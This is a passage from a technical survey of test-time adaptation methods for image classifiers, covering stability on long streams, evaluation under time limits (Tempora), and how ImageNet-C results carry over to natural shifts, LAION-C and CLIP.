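Mixing corruptions seems to do little damage in transformers. In *Not Every Correction Helps*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the 15 corruptions together at severity 5. A vision transformer scored 44.2% without adaptation, 56.1% with SAR and 56.9% with ROID. SAR had scored 54.4% when the corruptions came one after another, so mixing did not lower its score. In a ResNet-50, by contrast, mixing had removed almost all the benefit of recomputed statistics.

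Adapting to single images is harder, as the 12-point spread between Shamsi and colleagues' runs on zoom blur showed. To address this, they adapt several sets of normalization parameters in parallel, push them apart so that they do not all make the same mistakes, and average their predictions. They report gains of 3 to 4% with mixed corruptions, 2 to 3% with single images and 1 to 2.5% with shifting classes. These gains are useful but smaller than the variation between runs that prompted the method.

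### The tests of 2026

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found no decline when it ran Tent and EATA without resets on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5, with six corruptions in turn. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy had risen from 74.4% to 76.4%. This is weak evidence against the 2023 result, because the stream contained only about 51,000 images, less than 1% of a CCC run.

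The study also found that Tent, like recomputed statistics, can lower accuracy even with a fresh model for each condition. It did so in six mild conditions, though the losses were small, for example 1.1 points under the slightest change in brightness. Across all 75 conditions, Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, and on the hardest, severe impulse noise, it raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%.

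EATA did almost nothing beyond recomputing the statistics, and its accuracy differed from that of recomputing alone by only 0.09 points on average, probably because its filter was too strict for CIFAR-10-C. The study's version of EATA skips images whose predictions have a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average prediction. If that average is spread evenly over k classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity to it of 1/√k, which is 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but 0.32 for CIFAR-10's ten. A threshold that suits ImageNet therefore rejects nearly every image on CIFAR-10-C. The result shows the risk of reusing settings across datasets, but it is only weak evidence about whether filtering works.

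*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* is a much closer test of the 2023 claims. It repeated standard sequences 20 times without resets and also ran a full medium CCC stream of 7.5 million images. Its own proposal is to keep the teacher's weights fixed at their original values and let only the student learn. The student still has something to learn, because the two copies see differently altered versions of each image. These are accuracies with batches of 64:

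| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 times | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 79.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Tent | 20.1% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| EATA | 61.6% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| SAR | 79.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| RDumb | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 26.3% |
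| AdaContrast, averaged teacher | 81.8% | 18.8% | 2.4% |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 85.4% | 40.4% | 23.6% |

AdaContrast trains the model to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. AdaContrast and CoTTA both collapsed on CCC with an averaged teacher, but neither did with a fixed one. The study also measured the share of images that the source model had classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. In most tests, this share kept rising with averaged teachers and stayed level with fixed ones.

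Fixing the teacher made adaptation more stable, but it lowered CoTTA's accuracy by 17 points on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence. On CCC, the two fixed-teacher methods and SAR all did worse than recomputing the statistics, which involves no learning, although SAR stayed more accurate than the source model.

Press and colleagues had found that Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images, but here its accuracy fell from 77.8% on a single pass to an average of 20.1% over 20 repeats. Different learning rates or optimizers may explain the conflict. If so, the earlier result is weak grounds for trusting Tent on a long stream.

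Zhang and colleagues' method, GAIN, avoids the problem by never changing the network. For each class, it keeps a running average of the features of images predicted to belong to it. It computes what these averages would predict for a new image, estimates whether that prediction improves on the frozen model's, and mixes the two accordingly. Errors can still enter the averages, so an image counts for less in them when the frozen model gives little support to the final prediction. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on one pass through ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 61.9% to 59.9%.

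They repeated that sequence of 75,000 images ten times with a vision transformer whose unadapted accuracy was 44.2%. GAIN scored 61.9% on the first pass and 62.5% on the tenth. Two other methods, AEA and PAID, lost accuracy. AEA improved from 54.7% to 59.5% over three passes, then dropped to 8.0% on the fourth and stayed at 0.1%, the level of chance, from the fifth. A three-pass test would have missed this collapse. PAID fell gradually from 57.8% to 40.2%. CoTTA's accuracy stayed near 45%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 7.5 to 36.9 points, which made its confidence scores misleading.

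Not all methods that update the network failed. One called REM went from 60.8% to 61.8%. But ten passes are only 750,000 images, and ETA also looked stable on a stream of that length in 2023. GAIN may last longer because its network cannot drift, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on CCC.

The 2026 studies confirm the 2023 finding that many methods collapse on long streams and that short tests miss this collapse. *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (2026) also found that, among the earlier methods it compared, only EATA and RDumb held up somewhat. The stronger claim, that simple resets match or beat all other methods, now holds only in part. RDumb still led on medium CCC with batches of 64, but EATA led with batches of 10, by 29.7% to 28.1%. On repeated ImageNet-C, both EATA and the original CoTTA beat RDumb.

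Some newer methods prevent drift by retaining information about the training data. *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (2026) condenses that data into a small set of synthetic images before deployment and uses them during adaptation. Adding this to EATA reduced the error on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 58.0% to 56.6%. The method requires access to the training data, which a developer who downloads a finished model may not have. Such a developer can still schedule resets, and before using a method without them should test it on a stream at least as long as the one expected in deployment.

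## Tempora: adaptation under time limits

In the long-stream tests, as in almost all tests of adaptation, the next batch arrives only after the model has finished adapting to the last one. Deployed systems rarely work this way. While the model adapts, a camera keeps recording, a person sorting photos in an app loses patience, and a drone's battery drains. So a slow method can look much better in these tests than it would be in use.

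Researchers in neighboring fields noticed the problem first. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) argued that the usual plots of accuracy against running time describe offline processing and do not capture the trade-off that arises in real time. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tested training methods on a stream that delivered new data before training had finished. Slow methods had to skip data, and every method considered did worse than a simple baseline.

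### Giving slow methods fewer batches

Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, applied the idea to test-time adaptation. Their stream delivers a new batch in the time the source model takes to classify one. A method that takes k times as long adapts to only every kth batch, and the most recently adapted copy of the model classifies the others. These are some of their results for ResNet-50 at severity 5, with a reset before each corruption:

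| Method | Time relative to source model | Error if the stream waits | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| AdaBN (recomputed statistics only) | 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SHOT | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

DDA repairs each image with an image generator before classifying it, which takes so long that the unadapted model makes nearly all the predictions. SHOT, which fine-tunes most of the network for confident but varied predictions, did slightly better with fewer updates. EATA had the lowest error at every stream speed tested.

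Skipping batches helped more when the model was never reset. On streams that joined all the corruptions, Tent's average error was 84.6% when the stream waited for it to adapt and 65.6% when the stream kept going and Tent had to skip batches. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that Tent overfitted less to the early corruptions because it made fewer updates.

Tempora's main test is lenient because it assumes the device can run a second copy of the model without any overhead. In an appendix, Tempora removes the second copy and fills in the missed predictions with random guesses. All five of the slower methods tested this way did worse than the source model. Even EATA had an error of 85.3%, while AdaBN stayed at 68.5%.

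Sreeram and colleagues built their framework, Tempora, on this stricter version. They set time limits in milliseconds, so that a limit can represent a camera's frame rate or a user's patience and does not change with the model's speed. They also let one batch wait in memory while the model is busy, which helps methods that are only slightly too slow. AdaBN needed 41.1 milliseconds per batch on their graphics card, and at full load a batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds. When no batch could wait, AdaBN narrowly missed every second one and then stood idle until the next arrived. Letting one batch wait raised the share of batches it served from 50% to 97%.

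### Deadlines, delays and budgets

Tempora covers three kinds of time limit. The first is a hard deadline, as in a shop's surveillance system, where frames keep arriving and the system loses any it cannot process in time. The score, called utility, counts a lost batch as entirely wrong:

utility = share of batches served × accuracy on the batches served

Suppose the source model keeps up with the stream and is 18% accurate. A method that serves half the batches needs more than 18%/0.5 = 36% accuracy on them to be worth running, and one that serves a quarter needs more than 72%. A more accurate source model leaves less room for adaptation to help. If the source model is 55% accurate, a method that serves half the batches cannot match it even if it makes no mistakes on them.

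The operator can allow more time for adaptation by connecting fewer cameras to the system. The unadapted ResNet-50 could handle about 53 cameras at 30 frames per second each. With 13 cameras, each batch could take four times as long.

The second kind of limit applies when a late answer is still worth something, as in a photo app that tags pictures while the user uploads them. Each correct prediction then counts for:

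value = 1 / (1 + d/(T − λ))

Here λ is the source model's processing time, d is the extra delay, and T is the response time at which the value falls to half. Tent adds about 57 milliseconds of delay, so its correct predictions keep 15% of their value if T is 50 milliseconds and 94% if T is one second. Almost all of this delay comes from each batch waiting for the previous batch's learning step, rather than from the prediction itself.

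The third kind is a fixed budget. A drone inspecting crops may have enough battery for a few seconds of extra computation per flight, which it can use at any point. The model adapts until the budget runs out, then classifies the remaining images without further changes. Utility is accuracy over the whole stream, so it depends heavily on the model's state when adaptation stops.

### Which methods won

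The main experiment compared nine methods on a ResNet-50, using the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5, batches of 64 and a fresh model for each corruption. Five deadlines, five delay thresholds and six budgets gave 240 timed evaluations of each method. The table shows average accuracy without a time limit, and average utility under the strictest limit of each kind:

| Method | Time per batch | No limit | Batch every 39.9 ms | Value halves at 50 ms | Budget of 1 s |
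|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.8 ms | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| LAME | 40.3 ms | 17.4% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 17.4% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 ms | 42.4% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| DeYO | 129.7 ms | 48.8% | 14.3% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
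| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The first three methods after the source model do not compute gradients. NEO subtracts a running average from the features entering the final layer, and LAME adjusts the predictions so that similar images get similar labels. SHOT-IM is a variant of SHOT. CMF learns from entropy but keeps pulling its parameters back toward the source model.

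Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 corruptions and DeYO on the other five. Under time limits, CMF lost in 211 of the 240 evaluations, by an average of 15 points, and did worse than the source model in 79. ETA, which won on none of the corruptions without limits, won 103 of the timed evaluations. AdaBN won 55, CMF 29, SHOT-IM 26, DeYO 18 and NEO 9.

These counts depend on which limits the researchers chose to test. Average utility under the five deadlines shows where the lead changes:

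| Time between batches | Source model | AdaBN | ETA | CMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.9 ms | 18.2% | 30.8% | 18.7% | 11.5% |
| 56.4 ms | 18.2% | 31.7% | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| 79.8 ms | 18.2% | 31.7% | 39.2% | 23.9% |
| 112.8 ms | 18.2% | 31.7% | 48.4% | 34.3% |
| 159.6 ms | 18.2% | 31.7% | 48.4% | 48.9% |

When the system has no time to spare, recomputing the statistics is the best of these options. With twice as much time per batch, ETA is better, and with four times as much, the ranking is almost the same as without a limit. Even then, CMF beats ETA by less than a point and takes 64% longer, so an operator would rarely have reason to choose it.

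The best method also depends on the corruption. The source model is already 59.1% accurate under altered brightness, and no gradient-based method did best there at any delay threshold, even one second. Under low contrast, where the source model is only 5.4% accurate, ETA narrowly beat AdaBN even at full load.

### Why accurate methods lost

Almost all the extra time goes into backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that computes gradients. It added between 56 and 154 milliseconds per batch, compared with about one for recomputing the statistics. This delay led to two of the three failures that Sreeram and colleagues identify: missed batches and late answers. At full load, ETA correctly classified 45.6% of the images it served, but it served only 41% of the batches. To match AdaBN, it would have needed 75.1% accuracy on the images it served. SAR served about a fifth of the batches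 and would have needed 149.5%, which is impossible. With the strictest delay threshold, ETA answered every batch but lost 85% of the value of its correct answers.

In the third failure, adaptation leaves the model worse than it was. With a budget of one second, most gradient-based methods had to stop after 7 to 18 of the 781 batches. For the rest of the stream, all of them except SHOT-IM were 0.1% accurate, which is chance level. Unlike SHOT-IM, they had discarded the normalization statistics from training, and they had seen too few batches to replace them.

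This failure is easy to fix, so it is weak evidence about the effect of computation time. When Sreeram and colleagues let ETA keep the training statistics, its utility with the same budget rose from 1.6% to 66.5% on brightness and from 0.5% to 22.7% on impulse noise, better than SHOT-IM on both. Some of the losses under tight budgets, possibly including some of CMF's, therefore come from how the methods handle these statistics when they stop adapting.

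Tempora concludes that a deployable method should spend more computation on corruptions that are harder to correct, finish before its results lose their value, and leave the model at least as good as the source model whenever it stops. None of the tested gradient-based methods meets all three requirements. The first is the hardest to meet because nobody can reliably judge a corruption's difficulty without labels.

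*AdaShadow* (2024) found that updating fewer layers on mobile devices does not reduce the delay in proportion. Updating only the first layer took about as long as updating the last four, since a gradient has to pass back through the whole network to reach the first layer. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) introduces PACE, which avoids backpropagation by searching for a small set of numbers that determines the changes to the normalization parameters. PACE stops adapting when conditions are stable. It then adds almost no computation until it detects a shift and starts again. A sudden change would still bring the extra computation back just when the model is least accurate.

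### Other models, datasets and devices

Time limits also changed the rankings on a vision transformer, in 225 further evaluations on ImageNet-C. SPA, which trains the model to give altered copies of an image the same prediction as the original, was the most accurate method without limits. It averaged 70.1%, compared with 55.5% for the source model, but took about six times as long. At full load it served 18% of the batches, and its utility fell to 12.2%. NEO, which never ranked first without limits, ranked first in 81 of the timed evaluations, compared with 67 for ETA and 43 for SPA. Tight budgets did much less damage than on ResNet-50 because the transformer has no batch normalization statistics to lose.

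NEO did not perform worse than the source model in any timed evaluation on ImageNet-C with either network. *NEO* (2025), which introduced the method, also reported cases where it improved a ResNet-50 while every other method tested made it worse. The method is therefore a cautious choice, though its average gain on ImageNet-C was only about four points.

Even without time limits, no method improved either network by as much as a tenth of a point on ImageNet-V2's ordinary photographs.

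Learning takes longer relative to classification on slower hardware. Sreeram and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C on both a graphics card and a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Tent's learning step took about as long as classifying the batch on the graphics card, but 2.7 times as long on the Pi. At full load, Tent served 52% of the batches on the card and 30% on the Pi. AdaBN served all of them on both, with 77.2% accuracy, only 2.5 points less than Tent reached without a time limit. *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (2022) had similarly recommended recomputing statistics on small devices when speed matters most and using gradient updates when accuracy does.

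Memory is also a constraint, but Tempora does not score it. *BoTTA* (2025) found that SHOT was the most accurate method in most of its on-device tests, but that SHOT used a lot of memory and failed when the stream contained diverse shifts.

### How far the results apply

The count of 211 losses comes from one architecture, one random seed and each method's default settings. The seed probably matters little, since Alfarra and colleagues averaged results over three seeds and found very small differences. Better settings would raise accuracy, but the time limit would still reduce it. When they tuned Tent's learning rate on four corruptions, its error without a time limit fell from 56.4% to 52.2%, but the time limit still added about four points at every rate tested.

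The resets between corruptions matter more. They prevent the slow collapse seen on long streams, but they also hide the benefit that Tent got from skipping updates when there were no resets. The classes are also shuffled, which puts LAME at a disadvantage because it was designed for streams in which similar images arrive together. LAME did worse than the source model in all 240 evaluations.

Counting a missed batch as entirely wrong is also too harsh for some systems. Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a surveillance system could often reuse its last answer.

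In the surveillance example, a single camera at 30 frames per second would need more than two seconds to fill a batch of 64, so a limit of 40 milliseconds per batch makes sense only if the system pools many cameras. With 53 cameras, each batch would contain about one frame from each, and some cameras might be in fog or darkness while others were not. The benchmark's experiments gave every image in a batch the same corruption, and recomputed statistics lose almost all their benefit when corruptions are mixed. AdaBN's lead at full load may therefore not carry over to such a surveillance system.

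## Natural shifts and web-scale training: how far the ImageNet-C results carry over

Most of the results so far come from networks trained only on ImageNet and tested on photographs corrupted by software. Many deployed systems differ in both respects. Their images change naturally, and their models may have been trained on hundreds of millions of web images, some of them already blurry, noisy or heavily compressed. Gains on ImageNet-C might not carry over to such systems, either because the real shift is different or because the model already handles the corruption.

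### Robustness to synthetic and natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their natural shifts included the newly collected photographs of ImageNet-V2, the unusual angles and backgrounds of ObjectNet, and neighboring video frames.

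Like relative mCE, their measure of robustness takes a model's general accuracy into account. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 models trained without any special technique for robustness. The curve gives the accuracy to expect on shifted images, acc₂, from a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₁. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

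ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

For example, if models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 68% on shifted images, one that reaches 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points. A useful technique must also raise accuracy on the shifted images (acc₂), because effective robustness (ρ) can increase while both accuracies fall. This happened with adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered to cause errors. On one set of video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions averaged 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

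Across the models with special training or extra data, robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNet-V2 (0.24). Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only technique that helped with several natural shifts, and its gains were small and uneven. In the best case, extra data reduced the accuracy lost on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images did slightly worse on ImageNet-V2 than expected from its standard accuracy.

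However, ImageNet-V2 is an odd choice for testing the benefits of corruption robustness, because its photographs have no systematic corruption. The test shows that a model's average score on ImageNet-C is not a reliable measure of its robustness to natural shifts in general. It does not show whether performance on simulated blur predicts performance on real blur.

### Real blur, artwork and storefronts

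*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced four datasets to study that question. One contains 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Another is ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions. The third shows storefronts from Google StreetView, which the model sorts into 20 kinds of business, and the fourth shows clothing at different sizes and angles.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" also introduced DeepAugment, which makes distorted training images by passing photographs through an image-processing network while randomly changing its weights and internal signals. The table gives a ResNet-50's error on four of the tests. The storefront model was trained on images from North America.

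| Training | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Storefronts in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% | 56.7% |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| With both | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% | Not tested |

Every technique that reduced errors on simulated blur also reduced them on real blur, which is good evidence that ImageNet-C's blurs are a useful proxy for real ones. But the gains from augmentation were only a third to a half as large on real blur. With only 1,000 photographs, chance can move each measured error rate by about three points, so techniques with similar error rates cannot be ranked from the table.

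The gains did not extend to France. The ordinary model's error was 27.2% on North American storefronts and roughly double that on French ones, and augmentation hardly helped. French shops look different because of their architecture, and distorting the pixels of North American photographs does not imitate that difference. No technique helped much on the clothing dataset either.

DeepAugment even made the storefront model worse, although it lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 60.4. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) use "specification overfitting" to mean improving a chosen measure at the expense of the broader goal it was supposed to represent. A developer who picked DeepAugment for its mCE and then used it on storefronts would have had this problem.

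### ImageNet-C-bar: corruptions unlike the originals

ImageNet-C's rules discourage training on its 15 corruptions, but a model can train on images that resemble them. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives the example of overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph, which produces something close to motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays did much better on motion blur, without having trained on motion blur itself.

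To measure this resemblance, they represented each alteration t by f(t), the average change it causes in the features of a network's last hidden layer. They then drew 100,000 samples from an augmentation scheme A and found the one closest to the average effect of a corruption C:

distance = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c) over c in C‖

They used the closest sample instead of the average one because a few similar training images are enough to keep error low. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. Across 512 augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance went with a lower error for 12 of the 15 corruptions (rank correlations above 0.6).

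If augmentation works by resemblance, its gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, among them sparkles, a checkerboard of blanked-out squares and concentric waves. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on the original benchmark, 57.7% compared with 58.1%. They called the result ImageNet-C̄, pronounced "C-bar". The following gains, in percentage points of error removed, come from their results:

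| Augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (learned mix of simple edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its gain on the new corruptions because the network had mainly learned to handle noise. Networks trained with the broader schemes kept over half of their gains, so they had learned something more general. The new corruptions are unlikely to be simply harder, because five models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop.

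The choice of corruptions still matters a great deal. If the test had left out the checkerboard and one kind of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have done almost no better than ordinary training.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance also explains the dispute over natural shifts. Training on synthetic corruptions should help with real shifts that look similar to them and do little for others, and the two sides had tested different real shifts. The storefront and blur results fit this explanation, although Mintun and colleagues did not test real shifts themselves.

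Test-time adaptation has an advantage here because it learns from the deployment images and needs no training images that resemble them. But researchers often tune its settings on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, which Mintun and colleagues consider too similar to the other 15 to serve as an independent check. Settings chosen this way may work less well on unfamiliar corruptions.

### Adaptation on natural shifts

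Adaptation methods also gain less on natural shifts. For a ResNet-50, recomputing the normalization statistics gained 11.5 points on ImageNet-C but only 3.9 on ImageNet-R and 2.2 on ObjectNet. Schneider and colleagues found that the error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were already difficult for a ResNet-50 before adaptation. They concluded that on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet the network relies on the wrong features, a problem that rescaling cannot fix.

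When the images in a natural shift do have something in common, adaptation can add to the gains from training. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix misclassified 53.2% of ImageNet-R images, and updating its batch normalization statistics lowered this to 48.9%. Together, training and adaptation cut the ordinary model's error by 15 percentage points, more than two thirds of which came from training.

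Researchers have built broader tests of adaptation too. Sreeram and colleagues describe TTAB, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, as going beyond covariate shift and criticizing how much results depend on a method's settings and on the choice of pretrained model. The second dependence is easy to see in the results of *WISE-ATTA*, which compared several methods on natural shifts. These are their errors:

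| Method | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R, transformer | Sketches, ResNet-50 | Sketches, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 57.8% | 53.4% | 69.5% | 65.6% |
| CoTTA | 57.3% | 55.4% | 69.9% | 98.2% |
| SAR | 57.2% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| ETA | 54.0% | 48.8% | 64.3% | 59.4% |

On sketches, CoTTA was about as good as Tent with a ResNet-50 but failed almost completely with a vision transformer. With the transformer, SAR tied for first on ImageNet-R but was 11 points behind ETA on sketches. A developer who tested either method on only one network or one dataset could easily miss these weaknesses. The comparison leaves out the unadapted models, so it ranks the methods without showing how much each one gained.

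*WISE-ATTA* departs from the usual setting by asking a person for an occasional label. It requests labels for batches in which many predictions are confident, and picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model. With one correct label for every 320 images (five batches of 64), the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R fell from 58.0% to 53.9%, and the transformer's error on sketches fell from 66.8% to 59.1%. These gains were as large as those from switching to a better unsupervised method. Requesting labels may be the safer option for an operator who can have someone check a few images a day.

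### Networks pretrained on Instagram photographs

The first sign that large datasets might make adaptation unnecessary came in 2020. Schneider and colleagues recomputed the statistics of ResNeXt-101 networks, some of which had first learned to predict the hashtags of Instagram photographs and then trained on ImageNet. These are their mCE scores:

| Network | First trained on | Unadapted | New statistics |
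|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, same size | Instagram | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, larger | Instagram | 45.7 | 47.3 |

Adaptation improved the network trained only on ImageNet by 9.9 points, barely helped the Instagram-trained version, and made the larger network 1.6 points worse. Training on the Instagram photographs improved the unadapted network by 14.9 points, more than adaptation did. Schneider and colleagues report 3.5 billion photographs, while Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested what appears to be the same family of networks, report about one billion.

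Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so much varied data had already removed the shift in means and variances between clean and corrupted images. Corruption still more than doubled the errors of the smaller Instagram network, which misclassified 17.8% of clean images according to Hendrycks and colleagues and 38.1% of corrupted ones according to Mintun and colleagues. Recomputing the statistics no longer helped, but a method that corrects something else might still have improved the network's accuracy on noisy and blurred images.

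A network can also reach a low score without web data. A ResNeXt-101 of the same size, trained only on ImageNet but with DeepAugment and AugMix, had an mCE of 44.5, and adapting its statistics lowered it to 38.0. It clearly beat the Instagram network on this measure. On ImageNet-R, however, the Instagram network did better, misclassifying 24.2% of the images, while the augmented one misclassified 47.9%, or 44.0% after adaptation.

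Hendrycks and colleagues warn against taking the 24.2% as evidence of strong generalization. Instagram has many pictures of drawings, toys and tattoos, which ImageNet's collectors deliberately excluded, so ImageNet-R may hardly have been a shift for the network trained on Instagram. Hendrycks and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many images, and its error on ImageNet-R fell by only 1.1 points.

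### LAION-C: six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

The same doubt applies to ImageNet-C. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train large models, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar images in all four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. A model trained on that collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has learned from noisy and foggy pictures, in which case its score is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar damage.

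They therefore designed six distortions too artificial to occur often on the web:

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar color replace its tiles |
| Glitched | Segments slide sideways, colors separate and horizontal lines cross the image |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical strokes in the original colors replace the image |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it |
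| Stickers | Patches from other images cover parts of it |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighboring squares become much lighter or darker |

Each distortion has five intensities. To make the test feasible for people, Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs each. They tested 58 vision models on the roughly 131,000 resulting images.

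Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed around 60% or higher, while accuracy on LAION-C was much lower and varied more. Among nine models pretrained on a larger LAION collection, the standard deviation of accuracy on LAION-C was about 27 points, compared with an average standard deviation of about 10 points on other common tests of unfamiliar images. The distortions were also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024.

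The low scores alone are weak evidence that the distortions are novel, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that gave models trouble and set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. Their comparison of image features is better evidence because it does not depend on whether a model gets the answer right. The distance from the LAION images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, where 0 means that two sets have the same feature statistics.

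They also tested 19 university students in a dark room. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Across 11,400 trials, the best models matched or outperformed the best students. In earlier studies of this kind, people had recognized distorted images better than models did. So at least some large models can handle damage that they are very unlikely to have trained on, and exposure to similar images cannot fully explain their robustness.

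A model that learned to handle fog from foggy web images is useful for a camera in fog, even if it can't generalize to corruptions it hasn't seen. Generalization matters more when the corruption is rare or new, such as stripes from a failing sensor. In those cases, a web-trained model's high ImageNet-C score is weak evidence that it will work. Its LAION-C score is more informative, even though LAION-C includes distortions that real cameras don't produce, such as mosaics.

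### Adapting CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from images paired with their captions. It classifies an image by comparing the image's features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP is the usual test case for adapting web-trained models.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, adapt CLIP without changing the network. Their method, PTA, keeps a prototype for each class, a running average of the features of the images seen so far. If CLIP gives an image a probability s for a class, the image enters that class's prototype with weight:

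β = 1 − e^(−s/h)

With PTA's setting of h = 20, a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 4.4% and a probability of 0.01 gives a weight of 0.05%. PTA mixes each prototype with 1% of the class's text features, compares new images with the mixture to get a prediction, and adds that prediction to CLIP's own. Without the 1% of text features, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, which is chance level.

On ImageNet-C, adaptation made almost no difference:

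| Method | Average | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 25.7% | 13.0% | 55.0% | 33.0% |
| TDA, which stores features of selected images | 25.8% | 9.6% | 56.5% | 38.8% |
| PTA | 26.3% | 12.9% | 56.6% | 33.5% |

The gains were tiny even though corruption had lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 41 points, from 66.7% on clean ImageNet images. TDA's average also combines uneven results, including a loss of 3.4 points on Gaussian noise and a gain of 5.8 on pixelation.

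CLIP's 25.7% and the 60% that Li and colleagues report are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. CLIP had to choose among 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, and many of the models in Li and colleagues' study had also trained on ImageNet's labels. Comparison with older networks is uncertain too, because Huang and colleagues do not state the severity of the corruptions. An ordinary ResNet-50 is about 18% accurate at severity 5 and 39% over all severities, so CLIP could be well ahead of it or well behind.

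PTA may have gained so little because CLIP's initial accuracy was low. When CLIP misclassifies three in four images, its probabilities assign many features to the wrong prototypes. GAIN, a similar method, gained almost 18 points with a vision transformer that started at 44.2%.

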